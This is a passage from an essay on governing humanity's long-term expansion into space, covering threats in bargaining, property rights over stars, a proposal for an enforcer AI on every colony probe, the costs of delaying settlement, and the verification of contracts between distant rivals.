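Threats could make bargaining worse than no contact. If one group hates cruelty to animals, another can threaten to mistreat animals unless the first group hands over resources. If a unit of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, groups that spent 1 per cent of their resources on carrying out threats would cancel all the good done with the rest.

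MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent because of these arguments. A critic in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online discussion with Moorhouse in April 2026, asked why people should aim at a narrow target they will probably miss when they could steadily improve the society they have. Moorhouse had already conceded in another reply that a future with only a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value could still be far better than today's world.

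MacAskill's own advice is fairly close to the critic's. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he recommended aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards something good, because nobody yet knows what the best future would be.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that humans would come to agree with one another but not with aliens or AIs, since shared human preferences are too vague to settle the details. This view also affects the value of human survival. If something about the world leads all thoughtful beings to the same values, aliens might use our region of space well. Otherwise, most humans might not use it well either, by any one person's standards.

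### Rules for claiming the stars

Agreeing on property rights in advance could reduce the waste from a race to claim resources. This proposal assumes that groups with different goals want the same stars as a means to those goals. If competition had already eroded the owners' values, secure property rights would protect only what remained of those values.

Current law on extracting resources in space is unclear even for the Moon. According to the Stimson Center, a think tank, the Outer Space Treaty forbids nations to appropriate celestial bodies, while the Artemis Accords hold that extracting resources is not in itself appropriation. China and Russia have declined to join the accords. The main UN committee on space decides by consensus, and the Secure World Foundation's *July 2026 Newsletter* lists geopolitical tension and the UN's shortage of cash among the committee's difficulties.

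An early agreement could permanently favour whoever was strongest when it was made. A Forethought podcast episode (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. A rule that gave each star to the first arrival would then give nearly everything to one country. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill (2025) suggests temporary norms, or norms that take effect only under certain conditions, such as when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's.

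One participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* objected that treaties won't matter if one great power gains a decisive advantage. Moorhouse agreed that we shouldn't expect binding treaties to hold, but thought there were other ways to influence policy. He also thought advanced AI could lead to expansion into space within decades.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent AI, stronger than anything the colony could build, to enforce a few rules. News of a crime can take millions of years to reach the next galaxy, so punishment from outside would come far too late. Colonists couldn't seize other people's stars, create suffering on a vast scale, do anything that might destroy the universe or launch a probe without a copy of the AI. A supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, mentions the idea in passing,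 and other people had already been considering similar ideas.

This plan assumes that colonies' values will keep drifting apart and that some colonies will eventually turn dangerous. It would partly answer Buhler's worry, because everyone would have to take the same precautions and nobody could get ahead by ignoring suffering, but it would not bind aliens.

The plan is itself a form of lock-in, and a bad rule could last for ever. The AIs could also share a bug. If they all use one design with a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the whole system has a 1 per cent chance of failing. With 100 independent designs, each equally likely to be flawed, the chance that at least one fails rises to 63 per cent, but each failure affects only a hundredth of the colonies. Variety is therefore safer if the main danger is local cruelty, but a single design is safer if one failure could release a weapon that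 destroys everything. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the narrow rules.

### Waiting and bargaining

Forethought also suggests delaying settlement until people have had time to choose the rules. Delay makes sense only if the shared means are a first stage, so that better ends chosen now would still guide what happens later. Waiting would put very little of the universe out of reach. The region we can ever reach is roughly 15 billion light-years in radius, and its edge comes about one light-year closer each year. Each year of waiting loses about one part in five billion of the volume, and a thousand years loses about one part in five million. That delay would be worthwhile if it improved the use of the rest by even a millionth.

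That calculation assumes that nobody else leaves first. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that a serious delay may require more international agreement than is feasible, because companies and armed forces have strong reasons to go ahead. It describes deciding in advance how to allocate property as an especially promising alternative.

People might also waste the time. Some critics in the discussion with Moorhouse wanted to pause AI development now to work out how to make AI good at moral philosophy. Another participant replied that a pause might do ten times as much good later, when AI could help with the work. But one author accepts in *AI 2040 Plan A* that making AI competent at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

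Whoever enforced a long delay would also need enormous power. MacAskill told Wiblin that any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, and that people who win total power tend to be worse than average. He prefers a coalition of democracies to one country acting alone. If five countries each had an independent 20 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would is about 3 in 10,000. The risk would be higher in practice because countries influence one another.

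Rivals have reason to bargain only while their goals still differ, and each side must check what the other is doing. Dafoe notes that an inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival may also reveal secrets that make the inspected side easier to attack. Distance makes cheating easier still. In Forethought's example, Earl, on Earth, runs blissful minds for Andy, who is in the Andromeda galaxy and has promised to run copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep running Andy's minds for two million years before he finds out. An AI on each side could enforce the contract, but it would enforce a contract made under threat just as reliably unless the rules forbade it.

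MacAskill compares viatopia to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, which set up a process for making decisions and left many of those decisions to later generations. Agreeing on a process is safer than locking in an outcome, but selection could still undermine it. If votes depend on population or wealth, the groups that grow fastest will eventually have enough votes to change the rules. Fixed voting shares would prevent this, but they would also make today's distribution of power permanent.
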